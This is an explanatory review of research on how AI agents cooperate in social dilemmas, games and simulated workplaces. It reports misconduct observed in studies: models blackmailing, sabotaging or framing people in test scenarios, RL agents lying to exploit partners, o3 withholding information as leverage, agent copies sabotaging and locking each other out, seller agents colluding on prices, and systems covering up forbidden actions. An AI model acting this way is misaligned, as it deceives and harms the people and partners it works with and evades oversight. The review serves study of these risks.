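In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a longer public goods game, in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 points and chose one of two groups. The points that members contributed to their group's pot grew by 60 per cent and were then shared equally among all its members. In one group, after seeing the contributions, members could also spend points to reward or punish each other. Each point spent either gave another member one point or took away three.

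The researchers based the game on a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and others, which is also the source of the human figures in the table. Free riders are players who contributed 5 points or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
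| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

Every ordinary model contributed more than every reasoning model. But these are not matched pairs, and all the reasoning models come from OpenAI, so the result could partly reflect how one company trains its models. The three o3-mini rows come closest to a controlled comparison, because they differ only in how much the model reasons. Their average contribution rose with more reasoning, so they don't support the suggestion in the paper's title that more reasoning means less giving. The rise itself may be an accident, because the high-effort figure comes from a single run with large swings.

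The high-effort agents gave more but did not earn more. If nobody punished, the average payoff in this game would be 40 points plus 0.6 times the average contribution. This formula gives 48.2 points a round for GPT-4o, which hardly ever punished and earned 48.1. It gives 47.5 for o3-mini at high effort, but those agents earned only 37.0. Each point spent on punishment reduces the players' total payoff by four points, one from the punisher and three from the victim, so the gap corresponds to each agent spending about 2.6 points a round on punishment.

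Llama contributed about as much as people did and almost always joined the group with sanctions, as people eventually did. But people punished more often than they rewarded, while Llama gave about 17 rewards for every punishment. Because Llama maintained cooperation differently, its similar cooperation rate doesn't show that it would hold out as well as people against a determined free rider.

DeepSeek-V3's results show that a model's cooperation rate in one game may not hold in another. It contributed in only 23 per cent of Li and Shirado's public goods games, but here it gave 14 of its 20 points on average and never counted as a free rider. The games differ in several ways at once, including the number of rounds, the choice of how much to give and the sanctions.

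Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the reasons agents gave for their choices. Agents offered cooperative arguments 63 percentage points more often in groups with growing cooperation than in groups with growing defection. Agents in the groups with growing defection mentioned the Nash equilibrium more often. This fits the exam-question explanation, although a stated reason may only justify a choice the model would have made anyway.

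### Mixing the two kinds

A company may have no control over which models its agent interacts with, so Li and Shirado also mixed GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four. Each group played ten rounds of the public goods game, and its members saw one another's choices after each round.

If all four players contribute, each ends the round with 200 points. If one free rides by keeping its points, it ends with 250 and the other three with 150 each. If two keep theirs, they end with 200 each and the contributors with 100 each. A player always ends with 50 more points by keeping its points than by contributing them, and each of the others ends with 50 fewer.

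In the experiment, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, at least in the early rounds. GPT-4o then began to contribute less, and its contribution rate fell faster in groups with more o1 agents. The o1 agents contributed slightly more with GPT-4o than among themselves. In groups with two of each, the cooperation rate started at 57.5 per cent and settled below 50 per cent.

Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. These totals apparently exclude the 100 points each player received every round. With those included, the totals would be about 7,900 and 4,700, a much smaller relative difference but still a large one.

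GPT-4o's drop in cooperation resembles what conditional cooperators do among free riders. Although the model cooperated far more often than people, its response pattern was rather like theirs, and a forecast based on that pattern would have correctly predicted the direction of change in the mixed groups.

### Training on the points themselves

The reasoning models above were not necessarily trained to win social dilemmas. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train open models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, to raise their own scores in social dilemmas while playing against copies of themselves. The comparison between each model before and after training is close to ideal, because the two versions differ only in that training.

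One game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the moves renamed A and B. In another, called Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. A hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors determines who values the coins at 10 points each and who values them at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both say how many coins they want. If their requests total more than ten, each player gets coins in proportion to its request.

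If both players always ask for all ten coins, each gets five. The player who values them more earns 50 points and the other earns 5, an average of 27.5. If they tell the truth and leave all the coins to the player who values them more, that player earns 100 and the other nothing, an average of 50. Since they take turns having the better hand, both do better in the long run by being honest and generous.

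All the models ended up greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, their scores started above the level for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands truthfully and then asked for everything.

The human habits in the models' training text did not stop them from becoming greedy, because asking for more coins earns more points in any single round. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment, so it ignores that the partner is also learning and will become greedier in response. Since both copies learn this way, both end up with fewer points.

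Rewarding each agent for the two players' combined score produced the opposite result. These agents averaged 49.9 points with each other, almost the maximum. But against greedy agents they earned 17.5 while their opponents took 50.6. The reward favoured giving regardless of what the partner did, and the agents learned to do so. Few people behave like this in the laboratory, where most cooperators stop when others don't reciprocate.

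Piche and colleagues propose a third method, Advantage Alignment, which they adapted from earlier work on small networks. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the average alternative. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage. The new method also counts the partner's advantage, weighted by how well things have gone for the agent so far:

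own advantage now + βγ × partner's advantage now × (discounted sum of own past advantages).

Here β sets the strength of the extra term and γ, which is below one, gives less weight to distant rounds. With this term, the agent learns to treat partners well if they have treated it well. For example, suppose that leaving the coins to a partner lowers the agent's advantage by 1 point and raises the partner's by 3, and that βγ is 1. If the agent's past advantages add up to +1, the total is −1 + 3 = 2, and training makes the generous move more likely. If they add up to −1, the total is −1 − 3 = −4, and training makes it less likely.

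Agents trained this way averaged 41.6 points when they played Trust-and-Split with each other. They lost narrowly to greedy agents, earning 26.2 points to their opponents' 30.0. They behaved less admirably with unconditional cooperators, taking 44.9 points and leaving them 37.1.

The method is not yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents. The average of 41.6 could come from two runs at about 27.5 and six at about 46. If so, hardly any agent behaved like the average. All these runs used one Qwen model. With the same settings, all three runs on an Olmo 3 model broke down and produced garbled text. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, which rival companies would be unlikely to share, although the finished agent doesn't need that access.

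In the most informative test, new agents were trained only to raise their own scores, each against a partner that did not change. An agent learned to cooperate when its partner had already been trained with Advantage Alignment, but learned to cheat when its partner was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason only briefly. It would claim, for example, that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B went along with this. Both new agents started from the same human text and had the same objective. Whether that objective favoured cooperation depended on the partner, as one would expect from the formula for adding a reward to a habit.

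In a single run, an agent also learned to exploit GPT-5 Nano, the model that defected almost every time in Affonso's games. Evidently, a model that rarely cooperates can still be deceived by a lie. Piche and colleagues tested their agents only in the games they had practised, so it is unknown whether an agent that learned to be greedy over coins would also be greedier in, for example, a negotiation about delivery dates.

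### Training for character

Developers also try to shape a model's general character, hoping it will behave well in situations they did not foresee. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic using fictional situations in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The results bear on cooperation only indirectly, because these situations are not social dilemmas with measured payoffs, but they do show how far what a model learns in training can carry over to different situations.

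Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1 per cent.

They then trained the model on examples much less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. This also cut misbehaviour to about 1 per cent, with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader assessment, whereas training on situations like the test did little to improve conduct elsewhere. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles,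 the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

In another experiment, training a model on documents about those principles and on stories about well-behaved AI systems lowered its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think the model had been falling back on what it learned from human text about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. In one of the tests, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

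That explanation matters for predicting agents' behaviour from human data. A language model's training data includes writing about people, but it also includes people's stories about machines, and many of those machines are treacherous. An agent in an unfamiliar situation might draw on those stories. Records of how people treat one another would then be the wrong human data to use for predicting its behaviour.

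The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the researchers tested this with tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, which the character also favoured. They do not claim that the character would survive rewards for cheating, and the greedy agents of Piche and colleagues give reason to doubt that it would.

Something in Anthropic's training before it adopted these methods must account for most of its models' high cooperation rates in Affonso's games. Anthropic has applied the methods to every model since Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came before that, yet it cooperated almost as often as the later Opus 4.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is older still, was the most cooperative reasoning model in Li and Shirado's experiments.

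Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is less optimistic about character training in general. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

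The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues report the methods that worked best after many attempts, on older models and a limited set of tests, and the effects of their own first attempt did not spread to different situations. Lindsey's judgement covers a wider range of efforts and more recent models. A forecaster should probably expect new character training to have narrow effects until tests in quite different situations show otherwise.

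Language models sometimes generalise bad behaviour from training more widely than good behaviour. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code became hostile in unrelated conversations, although nothing in the examples rewarded hostility. The direction of the reward therefore predicts behaviour well in the trained task but much less well outside it.

Something similar can happen without any training. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four different models play a series of short games in which defecting is the equilibrium. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson, which the researchers added to the players' later prompts. The groups then played a ten-round public goods game with punishment, where cooperation had better prospects. They earned 153.6 points on average, 27.4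 per cent less than groups that had played no earlier games. In 62 per cent of the explanations the researchers examined, the models carried over pessimism from the earlier games.

When bland advice such as "Consider your options carefully" replaced the lessons, groups that had played the same series earned 251.1 points. The lessons, rather than the experience of playing, had therefore reduced earnings. However, the paper reports a cooperation rate of zero with both kinds of advice, so the extra points may have come from less punishment or from partial contributions. An agent that keeps notes between deals could become pessimistic in the same way by reading its own notes, even if its developers never changed its training.

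## Agents built with and without records of human play

The language models in the previous section all learned from human writing before their training diverged, so comparing them can't show what that writing contributed. Programs that learn only from rewards provide the missing comparison.

### Learning from rewards alone

Q-learning is one of the simplest methods of this kind. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a Q-learner that remembers one round can face four situations: both players cooperated in the last round, both defected, only the learner cooperated, or only its partner did. For each situation, it stores two estimates of its total payoff, one for cooperating now and one for defecting now, each assuming that it makes the best available moves afterwards.

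1. The program usually makes the move with the higher number, but sometimes picks a move at random, and does so less often as training goes on.
2. It receives its payoff for the round.
3. It updates the number for the move it has just made:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + *p* × best estimate in the next situation).

Here α sets the speed of learning and *p* is the weight on the future, which corresponds to the chance of another round in a human experiment. Suppose α is 0.15, *p* is 0.9, mutual cooperation pays 40, and the program's highest estimate after mutual cooperation is the 300 it assigns to cooperating again. One more round of mutual cooperation raises that estimate to 0.85 × 300 + 0.15 × (40 + 0.9 × 300), or 301.5. If both players keep cooperating, the estimate climbs towards 400 without the program using any data about people.

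*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learners with people in twelve versions of the game. In every version, players earned 25 for mutual defection, 50 for defecting alone and 12 for cooperating alone, while the reward for mutual cooperation and the value of *p* varied. The human data came from earlier laboratory studies and 240 new participants. For each version, the researchers trained 1,000 pairs of programs, in most cases until neither program had changed its preferred moves for 100 million rounds. The table gives cooperation rates in per cent, for people and then Q-learners.

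| Chance of another round | Reward 32 | Reward 40 | Reward 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8, 0 | 21, 0 | 45, 3 |
| 0.75 | 19, 0 | 60, 0 | 68, 31 |
| 0.90 | 36, 9 | 80, 39 | 89, 66 |
| 0.95 | 52, 38 | 83, 55 | 88, 60 |

People cooperated more in every version, by 29 percentage points on average, although in four versions the difference could be due to chance. But both groups generally cooperated more when the reward was larger or another round was more likely. The correlation between the two sets of rates is 0.87, compared with 0.89 between Llama 3.1 and the festival visitors in Barcelona, though the games were different, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Even a program with no human data can vary its cooperation much as people do, because both face the same incentives.

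A program built with a great deal of human data can also lack that pattern. In an earlier version of the paper, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 play these games. It cooperated about as often as people in the middle of the range but, as noted earlier, was insensitive to the reward and the chance of another round.

The Q-learners' cooperation rates also depended on how often they tried moves at random, a setting with no human counterpart. In the main experiment, the programs tried each move in each situation at random about 20 times. With about 1,000 random tries, cooperation rose from 55 to 85 per cent, slightly above the human rate, in the game with a reward of 40 and a 0.95 chance of another round. When the chance was 0.90, the same change lowered cooperation from 39 to 20 per cent. Even complete knowledge of the human players would not have been enough to predict either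 change.

### Similar rates, different strategies

Kasberger and colleagues compared strategies using a method that economists had developed for human data. It assumes that each player follows one strategy from a list, with occasional mistakes, and finds the mixture of strategies that makes the recorded moves most likely. Trained Q-learners make no mistakes, so a pair that always cooperates could be playing tit for tat or cooperating unconditionally. The researchers therefore forced one program to make the wrong move in three random rounds and recorded how the other reacted. For programs that remember one round, they could also read the strategy directly from the stored numbers, and the two methods largely agreed.

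In the four games most favourable to cooperation, between 83 and 95 per cent of people used some form of tit for tat or grim trigger, which cooperates until someone defects. Q-learners sometimes learned tit for tat but almost never grim trigger. Many learned "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round. Others learned "win-shift, lose-shift", which cooperates only after both have defected. Two programs that follow this rule alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection for ever.

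With a reward of 48 points for mutual cooperation and a 0.95 chance of another round, 64 per cent of the programs learned win-shift, lose-shift. Two such programs playing each other average 36.5 points a round because they alternate between cooperating together and defecting together. A partner who always defected against one of them would average 37.5, and the program would average 18.5. The programs' 60 per cent cooperation rate in this game therefore does little to predict how they would fare against a selfish stranger.

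The odd rule seems to arise by accident. While both programs keep defecting, their estimates for defecting may fall below their estimates for cooperating. If both then try cooperating at about the same time, each receives the reward of 48, which makes them more likely to cooperate after mutual defection. More random exploration made the rule less common.

Programs that differed only in their random starting numbers and random moves also ended up with different strategies. In the game with a reward of 40 and a 0.95 chance of another round, 23 per cent always defected, about 18 per cent learned tit for tat, about 18 per cent learned win-stay, lose-shift, and 13 per cent always cooperated. Variety in agents' strategies is therefore not evidence that they copied human variety.

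When Kasberger and colleagues trained the programs in groups of ten and changed the pairs after each game, as laboratories do with people, cooperation stayed below 10 per cent in ten of the twelve versions. Win-shift, lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger, a strategy that is common among people but that the programs learned without any human example.

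Sellers can also learn to collude without records of human play. In experiments by Calvano and others (2020) and Klein (2021), which Kasberger and colleagues summarise, Q-learners often settled on prices above the competitive level. If one of them cut its price, average prices fell and then gradually recovered, much as they would if the sellers were punishing the cut. Language models can collude as sellers too, but their training data may include text about cartels, whereas Q-learners aren't trained on any text.

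Whether pricing programs collude depends on details that a buyer of the software would never see. Asker and others found that prices quickly fell to the competitive equilibrium when the programs also updated their estimates for prices they had not chosen. Some Q-learners cooperate without any memory of past rounds, so they can't be punishing anyone. One explanation is that the two programs' estimates happen to move together.

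Machines can learn to cooperate without copying people, so an agent's cooperation is stronger evidence of human influence when cooperating does not benefit the agent. In a game with a reward of 32 and a 0.5 chance of another round, where cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, people cooperated 8 per cent of the time and the Q-learners never did. An agent that cooperates in such a game may have learned to do so from human data, although a developer could also have rewarded it for being generous.

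### Finding allies in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's attack or defence. Only one player can win outright, but winning almost always requires allies. Researchers often use the version without negotiation, in which players can signal their intentions only through their moves. If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of the squares for all players. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3 per cent.

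Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained an agent called DipNet on more than 150,000 human games. A later program, SearchBot, added planning to a model of human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, then trained DORA without human data. DORA started with random settings and played against itself. On each turn it picked some promising orders for every player, estimated an equilibrium among them, and learned from the result.

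In a two-player version, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 87 per cent over 26 games. Neither player has allies in that version, and one side's loss is the other's gain. The seven-player results were very different. In each row of the table, one copy of a program plays against six copies of another.

| One player | Six opponents | Score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
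| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA, first training run | 3.2% |

DORA beat the weak DipNet agents but did worse than average among SearchBots. SearchBot did far worse still among copies of DORA. Each program played well with partners that shared its habits. An attack may succeed only if one ally moves and the other supports exactly that move, and it often doesn't matter which ally does which, as long as both follow the same convention.

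The last two rows show two training runs that used the same method and differed only in their random numbers, yet each program did badly among copies of the other. A lack of human data therefore does not fully explain DORA's difficulty with strangers. DORA had learned one of many possible sets of conventions, and only partners from the same run were likely to share it. Records of human play help an agent that will meet people because they show which conventions people use.

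### Anchoring an agent to human play

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) combined human records with planning. Their agent plans with the penalty described earlier, of strength λ, for departing from an imitator of people. Suppose the imitator is ten times as likely to choose order A as order B, but B would raise the expected score by one percentage point. With λ at 0.1, the agent is still about nine times as likely to choose A. With λ at 0.001, it is about 2,200 times as likely to choose B.

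In Diplomacy, an agent with an anchor weight of 0.1 predicted human moves about as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weight of 0.001, the agent slightly outscored a planner with no anchor and predicted human moves better. DORA predicted only 29.1 per cent of human orders. In chess, moderate planning improved predictions of strong players' moves from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent, but too much planning made them worse. Strong players plan ahead too, so a pure imitator misses part of what they do.

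Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used an anchor during training as well. Their agent, Diplodocus, models players as following human habits to different degrees, with weights from 0.0001 to 0.1. After the opening turn it uses the lowest weight for its own moves, so it predicts fairly human play from the others but pursues its own score much more freely.

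The researchers entered four programs in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27 and 26 per cent. A program trained to do as well as possible against programs that imitated people averaged 23 per cent, and DORA averaged 13 per cent. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans. DORA was a mediocre player among people, since seven equal players would average about 14 per cent each.

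Starting from human data was not enough to keep an agent close to human play. One program began with networks trained on human games, then trained by self-play with no penalty for departing from human play. It got worse at predicting human moves as training went on. In a mixed pool of programs it scored 15 per cent, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 per cent. Language models whose developers now leave out a similar penalty could drift in a similar way, although their training usually rewards correct answers or human approval rather than victory over other players.

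Three expert players judged the tournament games without knowing which program was which, and all three chose a version of Diplodocus as the player they would most like to cooperate with. An agent that puts very little weight on imitating people can evidently still be an attractive ally, as long as it accounts for what people expect.

Meta soon built an agent that could also negotiate. Cicero (2022) exchanged written messages with people in an online league and ranked in the top 10 per cent of players with more than one game. By then, language models had begun to provide human conventions for many kinds of task at once, and research on agents trained on records of human games became less central.

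### Sharing a kitchen

Diplomacy mixes alliance with rivalry, so it is hard to tell whether an agent fails because it is selfish or because others misunderstand it. In the cooking game Overcooked, selfishness cannot be the cause. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it on a dish. Both receive the same reward for each soup, so neither can gain at the other's expense. The game therefore tests coordination and is not a social dilemma.

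Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained some agents to play a cooking game with copies of themselves and others to play it with a simple imitator of people. The researchers recorded only about 16 games between people in each kitchen, and the imitator learned from half of them. Agents trained with copies did very well together but much worse with a second imitator, which had learned from the other half. In a study with 60 people, the agents trained with the imitator did better than those trained with copies in three of the five kitchens and about as well in the other two.

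Agents trained with copies of themselves seemed stubborn when they played with people. In a ring-shaped kitchen, such an agent usually acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept bumping into people until they gave way. In another kitchen, it used only one of the two pots, and would stand waiting for its partner to collect a soup from that pot while the partner was busy filling the other. The agents had no goal except the one they shared with their partners, so sharing a goal was not enough for them to coordinate well.

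Carroll and colleagues considered whether the imitator might have helped because it was unpredictable rather than because it resembled humans. They thought this unlikely, partly because agents trained with a varied population of partners had the same trouble with people. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, 2021) gave the idea much more support. Its agents trained with many self-taught partners, including copies of those partners saved early in training, when they were still clumsy. The agents used no human data, but they scored higher with people than agents trained with an imitator of human play did, and people preferred them.

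*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) illustrates a gap in this approach with the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained by Strouse's method adds onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless. Its practice partners had differed in skill, but all had tried to score as many points as possible. Human records would help because they show people's preferences as well as their skill, though a designer could also invent practice partners with unusual preferences.

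More recent studies have varied the partners that agents train with. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent with partners that followed deliberately different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, 25 people scored higher on average with this agent than with an expert human partner. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that exposure to varied, imperfect partners also helped in a study with 40 people. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training one agent on many kitchens might force it to learn more general habits. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners, and its agents did better with people than agents trained with earlier methods.

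In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), language models such as GPT-6 Astra write the program that plays the game. The study also examines the models' prior knowledge of Overcooked and the card game Hanabi, since their training data may have covered these games. An agent built this way has no record of its partner's games, but it may draw on what people have written about how to play.

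### A model trained to predict people

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on text versions of 160 psychology experiments. The experiments contain more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur uses the instructions and a participant's earlier choices to assign a probability to each option in the next choice.

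Centaur predicted the behaviour of new participants better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment. It also did well when Binz and colleagues changed a task's cover story or structure, and on some kinds of task it had not been trained on. Such a model is far more useful to a forecaster than a single average such as 37 per cent.

Critics dispute how much Centaur has learned about human thinking. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the task descriptions or replaced them with misleading instructions. Centaur still often predicted the original answers well, which suggests it relies partly on patterns in the sequence of choices. Some of its success may come from people's tendency to repeat their choices, as with the base models that Shapira and colleagues tested.

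*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova and colleagues, 2025) had Centaur take part in experiments by itself. Its behaviour differed systematically from people's, although it predicted their choices well. Centaur is given a person's real earlier choices when it predicts that person, but only its own when it acts alone, so an early departure from human behaviour can affect everything that follows. Its predictions can still be useful, but a model that predicts a person's next choice well may not be a good substitute for that person over a whole game.

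Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on artificial players. In four economic games, it predicted people's choices correctly 64 per cent of the time, but those of artificial players only 35 per cent of the time. They considered this a good sign, since a model of people should not fit everything. The result also suggests that a model of human choices may predict machine agents poorly.

An agent that contains Centaur need not behave as Centaur predicts. Diplodocus used a model of human play to anticipate its opponents, then chose moves to improve its own score. Suppose an agent that seeks only to maximise its own points is in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs in the first section's table. If it correctly predicts that its partner will cooperate with probability 0.9, it expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting. If the probability is 0.1, it expects 0.3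 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. Defecting is better in both cases, and by a wider margin when the partner is more likely to cooperate. Earlier in the game, the same model of human play might lead the agent to cooperate, because it would also predict that people would retaliate if it defected.

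## What agents do when they work in groups

In a matrix game, an agent sees the payoffs and picks one of two moves. Agents working in groups have tools, long tasks and colleagues, and none of their options is labelled "cooperate". An agent may fail to help a colleague because it is unwilling, or because it overlooks a request or loses track of its own work. Human cooperation rates could at best predict how willing an agent is to help.

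### Help that costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried to distinguish unwillingness to cooperate from inability to do so. They put ten copies of a model in an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The copies started with different shares of 100 pieces of information, and each always had two tasks, each of which needed four particular pieces. A directory showed who held each piece. An agent could ask for any piece, send a piece while keeping it, and submit a task once it had all four. Agents lost nothing by doing any of this, and the instructions told them all to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

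Each agent earned revenue only from its own tasks, so a purely selfish agent would have had no reason to help others or to refuse. This makes the test easier than a social dilemma. A simple program that requested everything it needed, answered every request and submitted immediately completed 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 17 per cent as many, and the weaker o3-mini completed 50 per cent as many.

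The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system sent all the requests, the agents only had to answer them and submit their own tasks, so a poor result suggests they were unwilling to share. When the system answered all the requests, a poor result suggests they were unable to do their part. The table gives the results as percentages of the 204 tasks, except for the last column, which gives the percentage of the agents' private notes that mentioned withholding, bargaining power or putting their own tasks first.

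| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated | Notes about withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 0.1 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 39.3 |
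| GPT-4.1 Mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 0.3 |

The evidence that agents were unwilling to share information is strongest for o3. It performed almost perfectly when it no longer needed replies from other copies of itself, and in its notes it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent raised its output from 34 tasks to 100. Spelling out the best procedure, which included sending what others asked for, raised it only to 63, so the bonus did not work only by reminding o3 to reply.

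The same label doesn't fit o3-mini well. When nothing was automated, it answered 95 per cent of requests. Its output collapsed only when the system sent the requests automatically, and its notes hardly ever mentioned withholding. In that condition it also submitted only 61 per cent of the tasks it already had every piece for, which a refusal to share can't explain. The automatic requests may have overwhelmed it. Even o3 left more than half of such tasks unsubmitted, so unwillingness to share probably explains only part of o3's result.

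Yadav and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its output, though eight models are too few to rule one out. A model's play in social dilemmas did not consistently predict its behaviour in their study either. GPT-5 Mini rarely cooperated in Affonso's games and shared little in Yadav's study. Gemini 2.5 Flash also cooperated fairly little in Affonso's games, but in Yadav's study it shared readily when it received requests and had trouble making its own.

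No people took the same test, so the results don't show whether o3 was less helpful than an office worker would have been. But o3's bargaining looks like something people do. Human writing contains many negotiations in which information is worth money, and o3 may have repeated that pattern in a setting where it made no sense. If so, o3 was less cooperative because it followed a human pattern.

### Conflicting orders

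Anthropic made cooperation harder by giving three copies of a model conflicting orders. Each copy had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic tested each model in 120 runs of up to four hours. Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them.

How the runs ended varied widely between models. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed to stop or to settle the matter some other way. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, with one agent shutting the others out, or never ended. In other runs, all but one of the agents gave up. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview usually reached some settlement within two hours.

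In some Mythos runs, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and made peace, so a truce at the end doesn't mean that the agents behaved well throughout. Anthropic concludes that readiness to cooperate does not simply rise with ability, since a more capable agent can also use force sooner. The models come from one developer and probably learned from much of the same human writing, so this shared writing is unlikely to explain why some models made peace and others kept fighting.

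Agents may avoid conflict by working separately, so counting only the changes they complete can overstate how well they cooperate. When Anthropic had up to 80 agents build a computer game together, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 produced many conflicting changes that they never combined. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview combined most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got the changes accepted.

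In another experiment, between three and eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no private channel, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

Suppose five sellers each pay 10 per unit for a product, and 100 customers each buy one unit from whoever is cheapest. If all five charge 15, each sells 20 units and earns 100. A seller who charges 14.99 takes every customer and earns 499, until the others cut their prices too. Keeping the price at 15 is cooperation between the sellers, and their customers pay 500 more per round than they would if the product sold at cost. A price that stays well above cost is the sign of collusion. Matching prices alone would not prove it, because competition also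 drives sellers with equal costs to the same price. Simple programs that learn from rewards also reach prices well above cost, so the collusion need not come from human text.

### Ten people and ten copies

Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. An average cooperation rate does not reveal this risk, because it does not measure how strongly the players' choices are correlated.

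If ten people each cooperate with probability 0.37, independently of one another, the chance that all ten defect is 0.63^10, or about 1 per cent. If ten copies of an agent make one shared choice, with the same probability of cooperating, all ten defect 63 per cent of the time. Both groups average 3.7 cooperators. The table shows how often each group would fail at a job that needs a certain number of cooperators.

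| Cooperators needed | Ten independent people fail | Ten copies fail |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1% | 63% |
| At least 3 | 22% | 63% |
| All 10 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Copies of the same agent do much worse when a few volunteers would be enough, but much better when everyone has to take part. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from coordination games, where the forces that help language-model agents match one another's choices also make a group fragile when it needs variety.

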